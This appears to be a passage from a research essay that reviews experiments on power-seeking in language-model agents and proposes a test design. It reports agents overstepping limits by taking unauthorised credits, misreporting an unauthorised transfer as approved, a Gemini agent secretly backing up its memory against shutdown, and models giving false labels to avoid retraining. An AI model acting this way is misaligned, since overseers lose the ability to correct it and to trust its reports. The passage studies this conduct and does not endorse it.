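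In the two versions where the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it in 17 runs when it helped with the task and in one run when it didn't. An agent that simply liked having extra credits or access would presumably have taken it about as often in both versions.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also examined what the agents did and wrote in the 86 runs. In 83 of them, the agent seemed to be using the shortcut for its task. In 74 of those 83, it had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the limits on what it could do. One agent was 500 credits short and took exactly 500 from another team. If it had been gathering options for later goals, it would have had a reason to take more. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished.

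Some agents also misreported their actions, for example by describing an unauthorised transfer as approved by the finance department. The researchers don't conclude that this was deliberate deception. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, the researchers blocked the official route again, and the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when the agents had an official way to report that they were stuck, and a reminder of the policy worked equally well.

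These tasks were short and the agents had no long-term memory, so the results can't show whether an agent with a year-long project would stockpile credits. They suggest, though, that today's agents mostly break rules to get past a particular obstacle.

According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the closest study to theirs is by Mia Hopman and colleagues, who tested agents for scheming. An agent schemes when it covertly pursues a harmful goal that its task didn't give it. Hopman's group looked for self-preservation, resource acquisition and goal protection in realistic settings. They found low rates of scheming, but the rates depended heavily on short additions to the prompt that encouraged the agent to act on its own initiative. The two studies count different things, so their percentages aren't comparable.

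Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) reached a gloomier conclusion in *The Shadow Self*, after finding risky behaviour across 21 models in situations where nobody had asked for anything harmful. In one of their examples, an assistant at an overwhelmed hospital sends patient records to an outside service to save time. The assistant is again taking a shortcut for its task and gains no lasting power. The results also varied a lot with the persona in the prompt and with whether the prompt presented the situation as real.

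### Survival in a simulated world

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a simulated world where the main problem is staying alive. The world is similar to Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. An agent loses energy at every step and dies when it runs out. It can find food, share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to survive.

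In one test, two agents started side by side with very little energy and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials. When the researchers added one sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game, it attacked in only 17%. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with either prompt. GPT-4.1 and both Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, so there were probably only six trials for each model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one.

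Masumori and Ikegami think this drop suggests a genuine survival instinct, since GPT-4o was less aggressive when it was only playing a game. But a model that was writing whatever suited the scene would also change its behaviour when the scene changed. The prompt included references to dying and killing, a list of the agent's descendants and a question about its feelings, and many stories that begin like this include a fight.

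In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure from the north. When the path was safe, nearly all the models went to get it. When the only path led through poison that would soon kill them, GPT-4o followed the instruction in 33% of runs, down from 100%. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still went every time.

But an agent that wanted only the treasure might also turn back if it expected to die before getting there, so turning back doesn't show that an agent values its own life. That expectation would have been reasonable, since the models that always entered the poison got only about half as far as models on the safe path usually did. The coffee robot has the same reason to avoid being switched off. Researchers could separate the two motives by telling the agent that it would certainly deliver the treasure before it died, in which case an agent that cared only about its task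 would enter the poison.

The values that a prompt gives an agent can also affect whether it seeks power. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents that worked in factories and needed resources to stay alive. They used prompts to strengthen or weaken particular values. When they removed benevolence from every agent, the population quickly collapsed. Changing some of the values also led to deception and power-seeking. Resources were equally useful for survival whatever the agents' values were, so that usefulness alone can't explain the difference in behavior.

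### Newer models

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), describes bad behaviour in more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In simulated workplaces, some of these models secretly undermined research they objected to, helped a user conceal fraud, or leaked information to protect fraud victims. When they acted against their instructions, it was mostly because of moral objections. Few of them were trying to gain resources.

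Thorstad argued that an agent's other values can outweigh its reasons to seek power. In these simulations, though, moral values were often the reason agents overrode people. An agent that is sure it is preventing a wrong may want more control over what happens, even if it has no interest in power for its own sake.

There were also signs of self-protection. One Gemini agent, instructed to accept shutdown gracefully, secretly backed up its memory. In another experiment, Claude models had to label records of a Claude model refusing requests on ethical grounds. They often gave false labels when the prompt stated that accurate ones would help train such refusals out of future models, and did so far less often when false labels would have that effect. This resembles the goal protection that Bostrom predicts, although it was unclear whether the training would affect the model doing the labelling.

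Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that would produce failures, so their work is good evidence that such failures can happen but poor evidence of how often they do. They warn against using their figures to rank models. An agent can also cause serious trouble without a grand ambition. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that agents involved in a July 2026 security incident at OpenAI seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation was scored.

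### Which explanation fits?

The goal of finishing the task explains most of the shortcuts. Agents usually tried the official route first, took the shortcut much more often when that route failed, and almost never took a useless shortcut. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) similarly explains self-preservation as a result of pursuing a goal with suitable tools and an awareness of the situation. This instrumental reasoning doesn't require a goal that outlasts the task. But it doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o, when given no task, would kill another agent, unless the model took the rules about energy and death to mean that it was supposed to survive.

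Patterns learned from human writing explain that result better. They could also explain why one sentence about a game changed GPT-4o's behaviour, and why an agent that could have chosen any task wrote a leap-year checker. This explanation is consistent with Leibo and colleagues' idea that agents act as someone like them would. But people have written about every kind of behaviour, so it could account for an agent that shares its last energy as easily as one that attacks. We can use it to make predictions only if we know which role the model is playing.

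Some apparent power-seeking may be confusion about the instructions. In *Instrumental Choices*, making the rules vague raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 14. In earlier experiments, models often sabotaged a shutdown while working on simple maths problems, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that later analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions. Being told to finish the problems may leave it unclear whether a model should let a shutdown stop it. Confusion is less likely when an agent has opened the policy, tried the official route and then taken the credits anyway, although it may not have understood the policy.

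A standing drive, meaning a desire for power or survival that an agent has whatever its task, has the least support. Szeider's agents never asked for more capabilities, and agents permitted to take a useless shortcut did so once in 210 runs. But a weak drive might not show up in short tests with so little to gain. An agent might also hide such a drive if it suspected it was being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear remarks about being tested in only 11 of their runs, but an agent could suspect a test without saying so.

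A direct test would be to check whether a model applies a double standard to itself. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes detecting self-preservation from logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. For example, a model might recommend replacing an old system with a better one, except when the model itself is the old system. Neither the task nor an ambiguous instruction would explain that inconsistency, though a habit learned from people might.

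The explanations can also combine. A model might learn from human writing that resourceful managers bend rules, and then bend them only when its task requires it. The four explanations still make different predictions about what would reduce the behaviour:

| Explanation | What should reduce power-seeking | What probably wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| A task goal | Making the power useless for the task, or giving the agent an acceptable way to fail | Describing the agent differently while its task stays the same |
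| Learned human patterns | Changing the agent's role or the kind of story it seems to be in | Making the power useless, if someone in that role would want it anyway |
| Ambiguous instructions | Stating clearly which instruction has priority | Making the power less useful, if the agent still thinks it should take it |
| A standing drive | Training that removes the drive, or making power hard to get | Taking away the task |

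### How to tell where an agent's goals come from

None of these experiments shows whether an agent chooses its goals based on the means it has. Molinaro and colleagues let players choose their goals but didn't test whether changing the available means changed those goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied how useful the means were, but set the goals in advance. A better test would vary the means and let the agent choose its goals.

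Suppose an agent has ten hours and can choose between six projects, including a map of a town's bus stops and an index of old letters. It can complete any of them with its basic tools. In half the runs, chosen at random, it also has a second map-drawing program that makes the map no better and no quicker to finish. An agent with a fixed ranking of the finished projects should choose the map over the index equally often in both cases:

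P(map over index | basic tools) = P(map over index | basic tools and second program)

If the extra program makes the agent choose the map more often, the agent's goal depends partly on its means. The same was true of the carpenter when a lathe she didn't need changed what she wanted to make. With 100 runs of each kind, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 14 percentage points in how often the agent chooses the map.

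The agent might take the extra program as a hint that the researchers want a map, so they could tell it that a computer picked its tools at random. They could also break something after the agent has started. For example, if it chooses the map, they could disable its drawing program and make a replacement take two hours to get. An agent set on the map will probably spend the two hours, whereas a short-sighted means-driven agent may start on the letters instead. The researchers could compare the original agent with agents told to make the map, to find out how much assigning a goal affects a model's willingness to spend that time.

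The last part of the experiment would test for power-seeking. Before the agent starts work, the researchers offer it a larger computing allowance for one of its ten hours. The allowance doesn't help with its present project but would help with most of the others. They tell half the agents that this is their last project, and the other half that they will choose another one tomorrow. The different kinds of agent should then behave roughly like this:

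| Kind of agent | Does a useless extra tool change its project? | Does it pay for the allowance if it will choose again tomorrow? | Does it pay if this is its last project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-goal | No | Only if the allowance would help with the same goal tomorrow | No |
| Means-driven, short-sighted | Often | No | No |
| Means-driven, forward-looking | Often | Yes, if the allowance is worth more to it than an hour | No |
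| Driven by context | Often | Depends on which motivations the offer triggers | Depends on the same thing |
| With a standing drive for resources | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |

The offer has to be within the rules. Otherwise an agent might refuse it out of obedience, and its refusal wouldn't show whether it wanted the allowance. The researchers also have to keep their promise about tomorrow and let the agent keep its notes, since an agent that forgets everything overnight has little reason to prepare. Repeating the test with invented project names, as Molinaro and colleagues did with their potions, would help in case the agent just picks whatever is most familiar from its training.

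They would also need a model that chooses something, because an agent that spends all ten hours rereading the old letters doesn't fit any row of the table.
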